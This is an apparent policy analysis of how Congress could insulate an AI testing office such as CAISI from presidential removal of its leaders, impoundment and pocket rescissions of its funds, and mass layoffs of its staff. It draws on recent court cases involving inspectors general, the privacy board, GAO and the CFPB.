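The Supreme Court did not define executive power in *Slaughter*, or decide whether judges of specialized courts, such as the Tax Court, may keep their protection against removal. It also left open whether its reasoning applies to inferior officers or ordinary civil servants. It acknowledged that some offices may have no executive power, and cited an earlier decision that treated investigating and gathering information as possible aids to Congress's work. Justice Thomas declined to join this part of the opinion, which left it with five votes.

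If Congress created a five-member AI commission that could set binding safety rules, license frontier models and fine companies, the President could dismiss its members at will, because it would resemble the FTC in every respect that mattered to the majority. If the founding statute contained a for-cause clause, a court would probably strike out only that clause, as the Supreme Court has done before. The commission would then keep all its powers, and the President would in effect control them. Justice Gorsuch worried about this result for existing agencies, and suggested that Congress might have given them less power had it known this would happen. Anyone drafting an AI commission now should decide how much power to give it on the assumption that a President they distrust will one day run it.

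The director of a statutory CAISI is a closer case, because an appointee of the Secretary of Commerce would probably count as an inferior officer. If Congress added a removal clause to H.R. 9363, the clause's defenders could cite *Morrison* and *United States v. Perkins* (1886), which allowed Congress to limit the dismissal of officers appointed by a department head. They could also point out that the center tests models under voluntary agreements and makes no binding rules.

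Opponents would reply that *Slaughter* gives no obvious reason to limit its logic to top officials. The majority approvingly quoted James Madison on the "chain of dependence" that runs from the lowest officers up to the President. At the hearing the government's lawyer did not deny that the logic extended to inferior officers, and perhaps to career civil servants.

A clause limiting the director's removal would have a reasonable chance of surviving under the precedents that still stand. Congress would also risk little by including one, since a court that rejected the clause would probably keep the rest of the law. But the more power the center has, the weaker the case for protecting its director. Licensing auditors, as the Great American draft proposes, looks much more like enforcing a law against private parties than testing a model with its developer's consent does.

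Even a valid clause might leave doubt about who may dismiss the director. Under the common-law rule, it would be the Secretary, who makes the appointment. But the Congressional Research Service considers it an open question after *Slaughter* whether the President can fire an inferior officer without going through the department head.

### What Congress can still do

Congress can require Senate confirmation for a post, even one held by an inferior officer. This gives senators some influence over who gets the job and may discourage a President from firing someone without an acceptable successor. But the President can still fire the person in the post, and an administration can often run an agency through an acting head, such as Marco Rubio at USAID. Requiring confirmation could also leave CAISI, a technical office, without a director for months.

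Congress can also control how a board makes decisions. A quorum rule prevents a board from acting with too few members, and a supermajority rule can require at least one vote from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service suggests both as possible responses to *Slaughter*, but warns that they may stop an agency from acting quickly or at all. These rules are useful against a President who would use an agency's powers to hurt opponents or help friends, but much less useful if the President wants the agency to do nothing, which is the usual danger for an oversight body.

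#### Inspectors general and the 30-day rule

Inspectors general are officials inside federal departments who look for waste, fraud and abuse. Presidents have always been able to remove them but have had to tell Congress why. After President Trump fired two of them in 2020, Congress tightened the rule, according to The Washington Times (2025). A 2022 amendment requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice before a removal takes effect, with a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted in Law & Crime).

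In January 2025, President Trump fired inspectors general across the government without first notifying Congress. The senior Republican and senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to ask for the missing notice and reasons. CBS News reported that they had received no answer when a court ruled on the dismissals eight months later.

Eight of the inspectors general sued in February. Judge Ana Reyes rejected their request for emergency relief the day they made it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. In September 2025 Reyes ruled that the President had obviously broken the law, but she declined to give the plaintiffs their jobs back. She explained that the President could lawfully remove them again by sending Congress a notice with reasons and waiting 30 days, so the missing notice did not cause the kind of irreparable harm that would justify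 reinstatement (quoted in Government Executive, 2025). She put off the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*. By the time of the ruling the President had nominated replacements at five of the agencies, and the Senate had confirmed one.

The President also tried to fire Lisa Cook without the notice the law required, but she stayed in office. The main difference is that Cook could be removed only for cause, so a hearing might have changed the legal outcome. The inspectors general had no such protection. The 2022 amendment required the President to give Congress reasons for removing them but ruled out no reasons, and the President's party controlled both chambers.

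Congress could strengthen a notice rule by stating that a dismissal without notice has no effect, and that the official keeps the post and salary until 30 days after proper notice arrives. This would give courts a definite rule to enforce. For an AI testing office, a month might be long enough to finish an evaluation or testify to a committee. It is uncertain whether courts would uphold the rule for senior officials after *Slaughter*, since even a short delay forces a President to keep an official the President wants to remove. The rule would be easier to defend for an inferior officer such as CAISI's director.

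#### The privacy board and its quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether counterterrorism programs respect privacy and other rights. Congress created it on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission. It has five seats and a quorum of three, and its members come from both parties and serve six-year terms. It is probably more like a public AI testing board than the FTC is, because it reviews programs and reports on them but cannot fine anyone.

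On January 21, 2025, a White House official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two of the board's Democrats, asking them to resign within two days. They did not resign, and the administration dismissed them (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025). Because the Democratic chair was already due to leave, this left the board with one member, a Republican. The Record reported that the board could no longer open or close projects, although its staff could continue work the members had already approved. In an interview with Just Security, LeBlanc discussed how the dismissals affected the board's work, including its part in the 2026 debate over renewing a major surveillance law, and mentioned European concern about a personal data agreement that relies on the board's reports.

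LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025 and initially won. On May 21 Judge Reggie Walton declared the dismissals void, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members' Dismissal Overturned* (2025). The board's statute has no removal clause, but Walton concluded that Congress had intended to protect the members, partly because the board was structured like other independent agencies.

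On July 1, less than six weeks after Walton's order, the federal appeals court in Washington suspended it in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated*, the court reasoned that Congress must explicitly restrict the President's removal power, and that the board's statute does not do so. In October the court postponed the appeal pending the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*.

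The suspension left the board below its quorum, and the appeal was still unresolved going into 2026. The delay ended the dispute for Felten, whose term had already expired and who could serve no later than January 29, 2026 under Walton's order (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). LeBlanc's term runs to January 2028. *Slaughter* makes LeBlanc's case harder but may not end it, because a board that only reviews and advises could fall outside the majority's rule. LeBlanc would first have to persuade the appeals court that Congress protected the members from removal.

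Because of the quorum rule, the administration could stop the board from starting anything new by removing two people, without abolishing it or appointing loyal members. A quorum makes sense for fining a company or revoking a license, where one remaining member should not have the power of five, but it makes little sense for testing. Congress could let an AI board's staff begin evaluations on a fixed schedule and publish the results after a set period unless a majority of a full board voted to withhold them. An empty board could not then suppress a report, and the President would have a reason to keep the seats filled.

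#### Placing the body under Congress

*Slaughter* leaves one route to independence from the President largely intact. The Supreme Court said that Congress may establish independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, as long as they do not exercise executive power. The best-known example is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves one 15-year term. The President nominates the Comptroller General, subject to Senate confirmation, but cannot dismiss them. Congress can, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution for stated causes such as neglect of duty.

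This security comes with a limit on the body's powers. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court struck down a law that let the Comptroller General determine budget cuts that the President then had to carry out. It held that Congress cannot put an official it can remove in charge of executing a law. An AI office under Congress could therefore test models, audit how agencies use AI and publish what it found, but it could not license developers, fine them or halt a release.

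It is less clear whether such an office could force a company to hand over a model. Congress can demand information for its own work, but the Court regards deciding whether to bring enforcement lawsuits as an executive power. The office would also need the executive branch's help with some of its most important tests, because much of the government's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons is classified. A President who disliked the office's findings could probably make that help hard to get, even without the power to fire its head.

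Even so, this is the most promising arrangement for an office whose main job is to investigate and report. It could work alongside CAISI, which would keep its links to the intelligence agencies and its agreements with developers, and a disagreement between the two would at least alert Congress. The new office's staff would be independent of the President but not of Congress. In 1995 Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science and technology for more than 20 years. It did so by ending the office's funding, and never repealed the law that created it.

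## Limits on withholding the money

Congress may close an office by ending its funding, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment. The disputes since 2025 are about money that Congress has provided but the President or an agency head does not want to spend. Whether a court can make them spend it depends on the words Congress used and on who may sue.

### What an appropriation requires

An agency may spend an appropriation only for the purposes Congress named and may not exceed the amount. It must also obligate the money, meaning commit it by signing a contract or awarding a grant, for example, before the appropriation expires. By default, an appropriation lasts one fiscal year, from October 1 to September 30. After it expires, the agency can use the money to pay for commitments it has already made but not to make new ones.

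These rules mostly stop an agency from spending too much, so Congress has to require spending if it wants to make sure an agency spends enough. In *Train v. City of New York* (1975), for example, the Supreme Court held that the Nixon administration could not hand out less money for sewage treatment than a 1972 law had promised.

The 2026 spending law for the Commerce Department contains stronger and weaker versions of that duty to spend (Congressional Record, *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations*, 2026). The department must spend "not less than" $16.4 million on enforcing trade duties against China, and a NIST program that helps manufacturers gets a fixed $175 million. NIST may also spend an amount "not to exceed" $5,000 on official receptions, but it can comply without spending any of that money.

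CAISI's funding for 2026 has a maximum but no minimum, and the maximum isn't in the law. Congress gave NIST a lump sum of $1.249 billion for research, in a paragraph that does not mention the center. The center's share is in the joint explanatory statement, where the appropriations committees set out how they expect agencies to divide their money. According to Federal Budget IQ, the statement directs "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" to expanding its AI efforts through CAISI.

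Even a floor in the explanatory statement would probably not be enforceable. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had ended a program for disabled children that it had funded from a lump-sum appropriation. Congress knew about the program but had never appropriated money specifically for it. The Supreme Court held unanimously that courts generally cannot review how an agency divides a lump sum, and that committee reports do not bind the agency. *Lincoln* is one reason *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, describes this field as one of broad executive discretion that often escapes judicial review.

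Congress can make the statement binding. The same 2026 law gives the Economic Development Administration $400 million "in the amounts specified in the table" in the explanatory statement, which makes those amounts legally binding. NIST's paragraph does the same for about $405 million of local projects that members of Congress requested, so those projects have firmer legal protection than the government's AI testing office.

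In practice, agencies usually follow the explanatory statement because the committees that wrote it will also write next year's budget. This gives the center some political protection, but only while the committees care about the center and the department cares about the committees' opinion.

The rest of CAISI's 2026 money is even less secure. Transformer reported that the $10 million loan, spread over two years, came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress set up to help agencies replace old computer systems. Agencies apply to a board chaired by a White House budget official, and they normally repay at least part of the money. About a third of the center's budget for the year therefore depended on an executive branch decision, and Congress has not promised to replace that money when the loan runs out.

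The center's appropriation has not grown either. It was also $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that the center could use more, mainly for recruiting.

Congress had not settled the center's 2027 funding by mid-November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year. The Senate's bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a committee draft on November 12. According to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the House bill would give NIST $725 million for research outside the local projects, $119 million (about 14%) less than in 2026. If the House bill became law, NIST's director would have to cut spending,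 and no statute would stop the director from making the cuts at CAISI. The manufacturing program shows why a fixed sum helps. The President requested nothing for it in 2027, but the House bill would keep it at $175 million.

### The Impoundment Control Act, step by step

President Nixon refused to spend large sums that Congress had appropriated, and states, organizations and individuals filed more than 60 lawsuits over it. Congress responded by passing the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. The Act is based on the premise that the executive must spend what Congress appropriates unless a law permits otherwise, and it sets out a procedure for exceptions. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains most of the steps.

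1. A President who wants to hold money back must send Congress a "special message" about it.
2. If the President only wants to delay the spending, the message reports a deferral. The Act allows deferrals to prepare for contingencies, to save money through greater efficiency or changed requirements, or where another law specifically provides for them. Disliking the program is not a permitted reason. A deferral must end by the close of the fiscal year.
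3. If the President wants to cancel the spending, the message proposes a rescission. Here policy disagreement is a permitted reason. The agency may freeze the money for 45 days while Congress is in continuous session.
4. Congress can approve the cancellation by passing a bill, which the Senate cannot filibuster. It canceled foreign aid this way in July 2025.
5. If Congress does not pass such a bill within the 45 days, the agency must release the money.
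6. The Government Accountability Office reviews each message and reports any impoundment that the President has not declared. If the money stays frozen, the Comptroller General can sue, but normally only after reporting to Congress and waiting 25 days of continuous session.

The last step, a lawsuit by GAO, is the only one that can compel a President who ignores the others. GAO filed only one in the Act's first 50 years, over housing money in 1975, and the administration released the money before a court could rule.

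Without a lawsuit, GAO can only publish its opinion. In June 2025 it examined the Institute of Museum and Library Services, a small grant-making agency that the President had ordered to shrink. The institute did not answer GAO's questions, so investigators relied on sworn testimony, court cases, spending data and the institute's website. GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025) concluded that the institute had broken the law by withholding money without any special message, but the finding did not oblige it to release the money. A small AI office that lost its money in the same way could reasonably expect a similar report and perhaps little else.

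The Act also does not protect an office whose parent agency spends the money on something else. If NIST used CAISI's $10 million for research on building materials, it would not be impounding the money, because it would still be spending its lump sum on NIST research, as the law requires.

### Pocket rescissions

In a pocket rescission, the President proposes a rescission so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45-day freeze ends. If Congress does not act, the effect is the same as a vote to cancel the money. For money that expires on September 30, this can happen with any proposal that reaches Congress after mid-August.

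In August 2025 President Trump sent Congress the first pocket rescission in nearly 50 years. It covered about $4.9 billion of foreign aid in 15 accounts. One account held $520.5 million that Congress had made available for fiscal year 2025 only, for American contributions to international organizations. The dates below come mainly from GAO's review of the rescission message, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025).

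- August 28: the President sent the message to the House.
- August 29: the White House budget office instructed the State Department to withhold the money.
- September 3: a federal district court ordered the administration to obligate $10.5 billion of expiring foreign aid, including about $4 billion covered by the message.
- September 8: the message reached the Senate, and the 45 days began.
- September 26: the Supreme Court suspended the district court's order for the money in the message.
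- September 30: the fiscal year ended and the money expired.
- October 23: the 45 days ended. Congress had not approved the cancellation, so the Act would have required the State Department to release the money, but there was no longer any money to release.

Several of the other accounts held money that Congress had made available for two years or longer, but that did not protect the money, because only weeks of that period remained.

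#### Whether they are legal

The White House argues that the Act permits pocket rescissions because it does not expressly forbid them. Defenders, including the Foundation for American Innovation, can point out that Congress required deferrals to end with the fiscal year but set no such limit on proposed rescissions. GAO's position has also changed, as it acknowledges on its website, and its current view dates from a 2018 decision.

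GAO reads the Act to require the executive to make the money available unless Congress passes a bill rescinding it. A President who lets the money expire has canceled it without such a bill. GAO's reading seems stronger. Congress passed the Act to restrain a President who would not spend, yet on the White House's reading it gave every later President a way to cancel any expiring appropriation by proposing a rescission shortly before the money expires. It would also be strange to forbid a President to withhold money until it expires if the freeze is called a deferral, but allow it if the freeze is called a proposed rescission. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* treats the question as unsettled, and the Supreme Court has not answered it.

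Pocket rescissions may involve an earlier violation too. Talking Points Memo's *Russ Vought Insists He Has a Neat Trick to Override Congress* quoted budget experts who think the administration held back money long before it told Congress. They see announcing a pocket rescission in the last week of the year as close to an admission that it did. If officials decided in spring not to spend the money, the Act required them to send the message in spring, when Congress still had time to refuse.

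#### Who may sue

The organizations that expected the foreign aid had sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. In *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025), the Supreme Court found that the government had made "a sufficient showing" that the Impoundment Control Act rules out such private lawsuits. It added that the harm to the President's conduct of foreign affairs seemed to outweigh the harm to the organizations. The majority described this as a preliminary view, and the order did not decide whether the President may cancel money this way.

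The government argued that Congress had created a special procedure for these disputes, with the Comptroller General as the plaintiff, and that private groups should not be able to bypass it. Justice Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, cited the Act's opening section, under which nothing in the Act affects the claims of "any party to litigation concerning any impoundment." The government replied that this covered only lawsuits already under way in 1974. Kagan pointed out that Congress had not written that limit into the Act, and that the government had told an appeals court a month earlier that private groups could bring such suits. She added that private lawsuits had helped Congress defeat Nixon, so Congress had little reason to abolish them.

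Kagan's reading fits the text much better. But if the majority's preliminary view became the final rule, a pocket rescission would be almost impossible to stop. Only the Comptroller General could sue, and would normally have to wait 25 days before suing, while the money might expire in five days.

#### The 2026 pocket rescission

On the evening of Friday, September 25, 2026, the President proposed to cancel $810 million in 11 accounts, leaving Congress five days to act. The House had announced nine days earlier that it would not return until November, according to the Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026). The money was for domestic programs, including services for refugees, education for migrant students, housing counseling, and a Justice Department office that works to reduce racial tensions. Cato, a libertarian think tank, thought the programs wasteful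 but objected to the President canceling the money on his own.

GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) restated four days later that the President could not hold the money past its expiration date. Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reported that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, dismissed the opinion and called GAO "hyper partisan." Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, also considered the maneuver illegal.

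States, education grantees and housing groups sued within days. On September 30, before the deadline, Judge Jia Cobb in Washington suspended the expiry of nearly $56 million in housing counseling grants, without deciding whether the groups were likely to win (Hood-Nuño, 2026, *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*). Such an order may matter more than an eventual ruling on the law, because a court generally cannot revive expired funds. In their California lawsuit, the states argue that the cancellation violates both the 1974 Act and the Constitution, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026). These cases do not involve foreign affairs, which weighed in the President's favor in 2025, so they are a better test of what would happen to a domestic oversight body.

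On August 4, 2026, the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled, six to four, that the Environmental Protection Agency had probably broken the law by ending grants under a $20 billion climate program because it disagreed with the policy. The ruling reversed a panel of the same court, but the judges put it on hold so that the agency could go to the Supreme Court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong to terminate climate* (2026). But on August 21 the same court threw out an order against the budget office's broad pause on federal grants and loans. *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the judges considered the case moot because the office had withdrawn the memorandum announcing the pause. An agency can therefore sometimes avoid a ruling by withdrawing a policy, even after the policy has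 caused harm.

Congress could close the gap with a short amendment. Representative Brendan Boyle has proposed requiring the budget office to release money at least 90 days before it expires, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending approved by*. That deadline would leave time for a lawsuit and for the agency to spend the money sensibly.

Congress made NIST's research money available "until expended," which happens to protect CAISI from pocket rescissions because the money does not expire. A President could freeze it for 45 days but would then have to release it. NIST could still lawfully spend the money on something other than CAISI.

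### The CFPB and money from the Federal Reserve

One way to avoid these problems is to keep a body out of the annual budget. Congress did this in 2010 for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes and enforces rules for banks and lenders. The director determines how much is "reasonably necessary" for the bureau's work, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings," up to a cap. Payday lenders argued that this violated the Constitution's rule that money may leave the Treasury only under an appropriation. The Supreme Court rejected their argument by seven votes to two in 2024, so Congress could lawfully fund an AI oversight body in a similar way.

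The arrangement protected the bureau from annual budget fights for more than a decade. In 2025, Congress and the bureau's acting director attacked the arrangement.

Congress acted first, using the tax and spending law of July 2025 to lower the cap from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. That reduced the most the bureau could draw in a year from about $823 million to about $446 million. The cut was plainly lawful, and it needed only a simple majority in the Senate because Congress used the budget procedure that avoids a filibuster.

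The second attack came from inside the executive branch. Vought was then both the budget director and the bureau's acting director, and was trying to lay off most of the bureau's staff. In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice, concluded that "combined earnings" meant what the Federal Reserve had left after paying interest. The Federal Reserve was paying more interest than it earned, so on this reading it had nothing to transfer. Vought adopted the opinion and declined to ask for more money.

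Three district judges rejected the opinion, according to the National Law Review:

- On December 30, 2025, Judge Amy Berman Jackson in Washington held that "combined earnings" means everything the Federal Reserve earns before it deducts expenses. The bureau's employee union had brought the case.
- In March 2026 Judge Edward Davila in California agreed, and added that the director has a duty to request the money the bureau needs.
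- On September 25, 2026, Judge Ann Aiken in Oregon reached the same conclusions in a lawsuit by 22 states and the District of Columbia. She was the first to hold that the refusal also violated the Constitution, The Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) noted.

Aiken observed that the Office of Legal Counsel had applied its own definition inconsistently, deducting interest but no other expenses. Its reading would also have made the bureau's budget depend on interest rates, which have nothing to do with how much work consumer protection requires. She reasoned that the director has a duty to ask for money, because Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to transfer whatever the director found necessary, and that order makes no sense if the director can stay silent. Refusing to use the mechanism amounted to taking over Congress's power to decide what the government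 funds.

By the time Aiken ruled, Vought had requested money under protest because the earlier courts had ordered him to. The Federal Reserve was also making a profit again. Aiken still declined to treat the case as moot, since the same dispute could return if the Federal Reserve lost money again. She canceled Vought's decisions but did not order any particular payment, because the fiscal year was nearly over.

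According to the National Law Review, the bureau has not appealed any of the three rulings and probably won't. The Review also reported that Vought was no longer acting director and that the President had nominated Bruce Johnson as permanent director. Judge Jackson's decision alone should stop a successor from using the 2025 opinion to justify not asking for money.

The rulings leave a large weakness, because the director still decides what is "reasonably necessary" and, since 2020, the President has been able to dismiss the director at will. A director who wanted a small bureau that did little could request a small sum and defend it as an honest estimate. A court would find that much harder to overturn than a request for nothing. The bureau's founders mainly wanted to protect it from a hostile Congress, and they left the amount of the request to a director they expected the President could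 not fire without cause.

### Comparing the funding models

No source of money resists every attack, and the ones that resist most also leave elected legislators with less control.

| Funding model | Example | Resists | Still vulnerable to | Cost in legislative control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year appropriation | Minority Business Development Agency | Neglect by Congress, which must revisit the sum every year | Pocket rescissions, budget cuts, gaps when Congress misses its deadline | None |
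| Multi-year or no-year appropriation | NIST's research account | Short budget gaps; pocket rescissions, until the final weeks of multi-year money | Budget cuts; diversion within a lump sum | Small: Congress loses some yearly leverage |
| Fees | US patent office | Pressure to save taxpayers' money | Falling revenue, pressure from those who pay, a leader who sets no fees | Small if Congress must release the fees, large if not |
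| Independent source | CFPB | Annual budget fights and pocket rescissions | A lower cap; a leader who asks for too little | Large |

Fee funding doesn't always make an agency independent, though it looks attractive for an AI testing office because the companies it tests are rich and taxpayers would pay nothing. The patent office expects to cover its entire 2026 budget of $4.956 billion from fees, but Congress still sets that figure each year. If the patent office collects more, it must send the appropriations committees a spending plan before it can use the excess. The fees in the Great American AI Act draft would not need an appropriation, but as at the CFPB, a director could leave the center without money, in this case by never issuing the rule that sets the fees.

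Fees can also affect an office's judgment. If a few developers provide most of its income, its leaders may hesitate to do anything that could drive one away, particularly when testing is voluntary. A fixed levy based on a developer's revenue would reduce this risk, because the developer would owe the money whether or not it liked the results. An endowment from private donors would avoid the budget process, but it suits bodies outside government better than a federal office.

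When Congress gives up control of an agency's annual budget, it loses its most practical way to correct an agency that wastes money or exceeds its powers. Using the budget doesn't require anyone to win a lawsuit or pass a new founding statute. Critics of the CFPB have complained from the start that the bureau escapes this control.

An office that only tests models and publishes the results can get most of the benefit within the ordinary budget. Congress could state in the text of the spending law that "not less than" a given sum "shall be for" the center, and keep that money available "until expended," as NIST's research money already is. NIST could not then spend the center's share on other work, and a freeze late in the fiscal year could not make the money lapse. Congress could also forbid the department to use any of its money to close the center or move its functions elsewhere. Officials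 who spent money on the closure anyway would violate the Antideficiency Act, although the Justice Department has apparently never prosecuted anyone under it.

The appropriations committees have reasons to use funding floors sparingly. Every program's supporters would like one, and each floor makes it harder for an agency to respond when its needs change. In a year when Congress cuts NIST's research budget by $119 million, guaranteeing CAISI $10 million would mean deeper cuts to other laboratories. The committees would have to decide that testing AI models matters more than some of those laboratories' work, a decision they have so far left to NIST.

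## Limits on laying off the staff, and who can sue

A guaranteed $10 million would not keep CAISI testing models if the Commerce Department dismissed the people who run the tests. Federal law gives most career civil servants some individual protection against losing their jobs, but it does not protect the team as a whole. To save the team, someone has to persuade a court that the agency cannot obey the law without its staff. A union and several nonprofit groups have been trying to do that for the CFPB since February 2025. They have blocked mass layoffs for nearly all of that time, but the bureau has still lost almost 40% of its staff.

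### How a reduction in force works

An agency may carry out a reduction in force when it reorganizes, runs short of money or has too little work. Under the rules that applied to the layoffs of 2025, the process went roughly like this:

1. The agency's leaders decide which positions to abolish.
2. Managers define the part of the agency within which employees compete to stay, and group similar jobs together.
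3. They rank the employees in each group by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance ratings.
4. The lowest-ranked employees lose their jobs first. Some of the others can move into a position held by someone who ranks below them.
5. The agency gives each person 60 days' written notice. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, can shorten this to 30 days.

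Employees who think the agency broke these rules can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order reinstatement with back pay. The administration has also argued that the President can dismiss civil servants without following the civil service laws. A federal judge in New York rejected that argument in October 2026, according to Wagner (2026), in *Judge*.

Nearly all of these rules concern which employees lose their jobs. The leaders first choose how many positions to abolish, and the rules barely restrict that choice. If the leaders abolish every job in a unit, the ranking makes no difference. The ranking also works against new technical offices, because it rewards long service and takes little account of scarce skills.

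### Probationary and term employees

Many people in a new office lack even this protection. New federal employees usually serve a probationary period of one or two years. During that time, the agency can dismiss them with a short written notice, and they have very limited rights of appeal. Under an April 2025 executive order, a probationer's job ends automatically unless the agency certifies that keeping the person would benefit the public. Term employees, hired for a fixed period, have no right to renewal. Agencies like term appointments for technical specialists because they are quick to arrange and suit people who plan to return to industry.

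NIST and its AI institute were exposed for this reason in early 2025. In February, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 people, most of them probationary employees, and that the cuts would gut the AI Safety Institute. In early March, the Commerce Department dismissed just over 70 probationary employees at NIST. It is unclear how many of them worked for the institute.

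The dismissed employees then got their jobs back for a few weeks. A judge in Maryland ordered Commerce and 17 other agencies to reinstate their probationary employees, on the ground that the agencies had carried out mass layoffs without giving states the notice required by law. Commerce took back 791 people across the department. An appeals court suspended the order on April 9, and Commerce dismissed the employees again within days. In September the appeals court ruled that the states that brought the case lacked standing.

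In a second lawsuit, in California, the judge found in September 2025 that OPM had unlawfully directed agencies to dismiss their probationary employees. He declined to order the agencies to reinstate them, partly because many had found other work by then and partly because he expected the Supreme Court to overturn such an order.

### How many people a statute requires

Congress seldom sets the number of employees an agency must have, but a mandatory duty implies a minimum staff because the agency needs enough people to carry it out. The CFPB's statute, for example, requires it to run a telephone line, website and database for consumer complaints, to publish certain reports, and to have an ombudsman for private student loans. It also requires offices for groups such as service members and older Americans.

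The administration's lawyers argue that the CFPB's director decides how many people these duties require, but they have not claimed that the bureau may abandon the duties. The statute does let the director "fix the number" of employees. In April 2025 the bureau's leaders thought about 200 people would be enough, but by March 2026 they wanted to keep 556. Congress had not added to the bureau's duties in between, which suggests that the leaders had not seriously tried to work out how many people the bureau needed when they made the first estimate.

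The statute therefore does imply a minimum staff, but that minimum is hard to measure. It is clearest where the statute names a single post. When the bureau dismissed its student loan ombudsman along with its other term employees in February 2025, a required official was clearly missing. The minimum is vaguest for duties such as supervising large banks, which 50 people could do, but much less well than 500. Evaluating AI models, the main duty in H.R. 9363, is closer to supervising banks.

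Congress can strengthen the minimum by restricting who may cut the staff. After Hurricane Katrina, it barred the Department of Homeland Security from substantially reducing the functions of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). In late 2025, senior department officials told FEMA's leaders to plan a 50% staffing cut. Judge Susan Illston in California ruled in September 2026 that this was unlawful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was* (2026). She thought the figure appeared to have no basis. CAISI's position inside Commerce resembles FEMA's inside Homeland Security, and a similar clause in H.R. 9363 would give a court a specific limit to enforce against the Commerce Secretary.

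### *NTEU v. Vought*

The lawsuit over the CFPB is the fullest test so far of whether a court can stop an administration from emptying an agency that Congress created of its staff. The National Treasury Employees Union (NTEU) represents many of the bureau's employees. Russell Vought ran the bureau as acting director from February 2025 until the end of July 2026.

#### From the first layoffs to the injunction

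Vought took over the bureau on February 7, 2025. Three days later he told the staff by email not to "perform any work tasks" without written approval. Within about a week the bureau had dismissed 85 probationary and 130 term employees, canceled contracts across whole divisions, and prepared to lay off about 1,200 more people with 30 days' notice. A senior official told colleagues that the remaining employees would be laid off in a later round.

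The union, a staff association, the NAACP and other groups that rely on the bureau's work had sued on February 9. The court scheduled a hearing for the afternoon of February 14. Sixteen minutes before the hearing was due to start, the bureau told OPM that it needed the last of the layoff paperwork "now," according to Judge Cornelia Pillard's dissent in the D.C. Circuit's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025). The bureau did not finish in time, and both sides agreed that afternoon to an order freezing the dismissals.

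On March 28, after two days of testimony, Judge Amy Berman Jackson in Washington issued a preliminary injunction, an order that preserves the situation until a court decides the case. She found that the bureau's leaders were trying to close it and had "no intention of operating the CFPB at all." She ordered them to reinstate the dismissed employees and barred them from dismissing anyone except for individual performance or misconduct. She also restored the canceled contracts and ordered the bureau to keep its complaint service running.

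On April 11, the appeals court loosened the order to let the bureau lay off employees it had individually assessed as unnecessary for its statutory duties. Within days the bureau sent layoff notices to more than 80% of its staff, which would have left about 200 of roughly 1,750 people. It said it had made the required assessments. The appeals court restored the full ban on April 28. Judge Neomi Rao dissented, objecting that the bureau now had to get a judge's approval for its management decisions (American Banker's *Appeals Court to CFPB*).

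#### The panel ruling and the rehearing

On August 15, 2025, an appeals court panel voted two to one to cancel the injunction. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Rao, agreed that officials may not close an agency that Congress created. He did not dispute that Vought had at one point decided to do so. The majority ruled against the plaintiffs because it found that none of them had brought the right kind of claim. Judge Pillard, dissenting, answered that Congress could not have meant to leave the bureau's existence to an unexplained presidential decision.

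The panel's ruling did not take effect while the plaintiffs sought a rehearing by the full court, so the injunction stayed in force. The full court agreed in December 2025 to rehear the case, as the Constitutional Accountability Center's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* recounts, and that set aside the panel's ruling. The full court heard arguments in February 2026 but has not ruled.

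On March 31, 2026, the bureau adopted its new plan. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, reported that the plan would cut the workforce to about 556 employees, from 1,174 at the time and 1,723 earlier. The administration asked the full court to let it carry out the plan immediately, arguing that the plan proved it no longer meant to close the bureau. On June 19 the court refused and sent the case back to Judge Jackson to decide whether the new plan justified changing the injunction. It also rejected the administration's request for a 45-day deadline.

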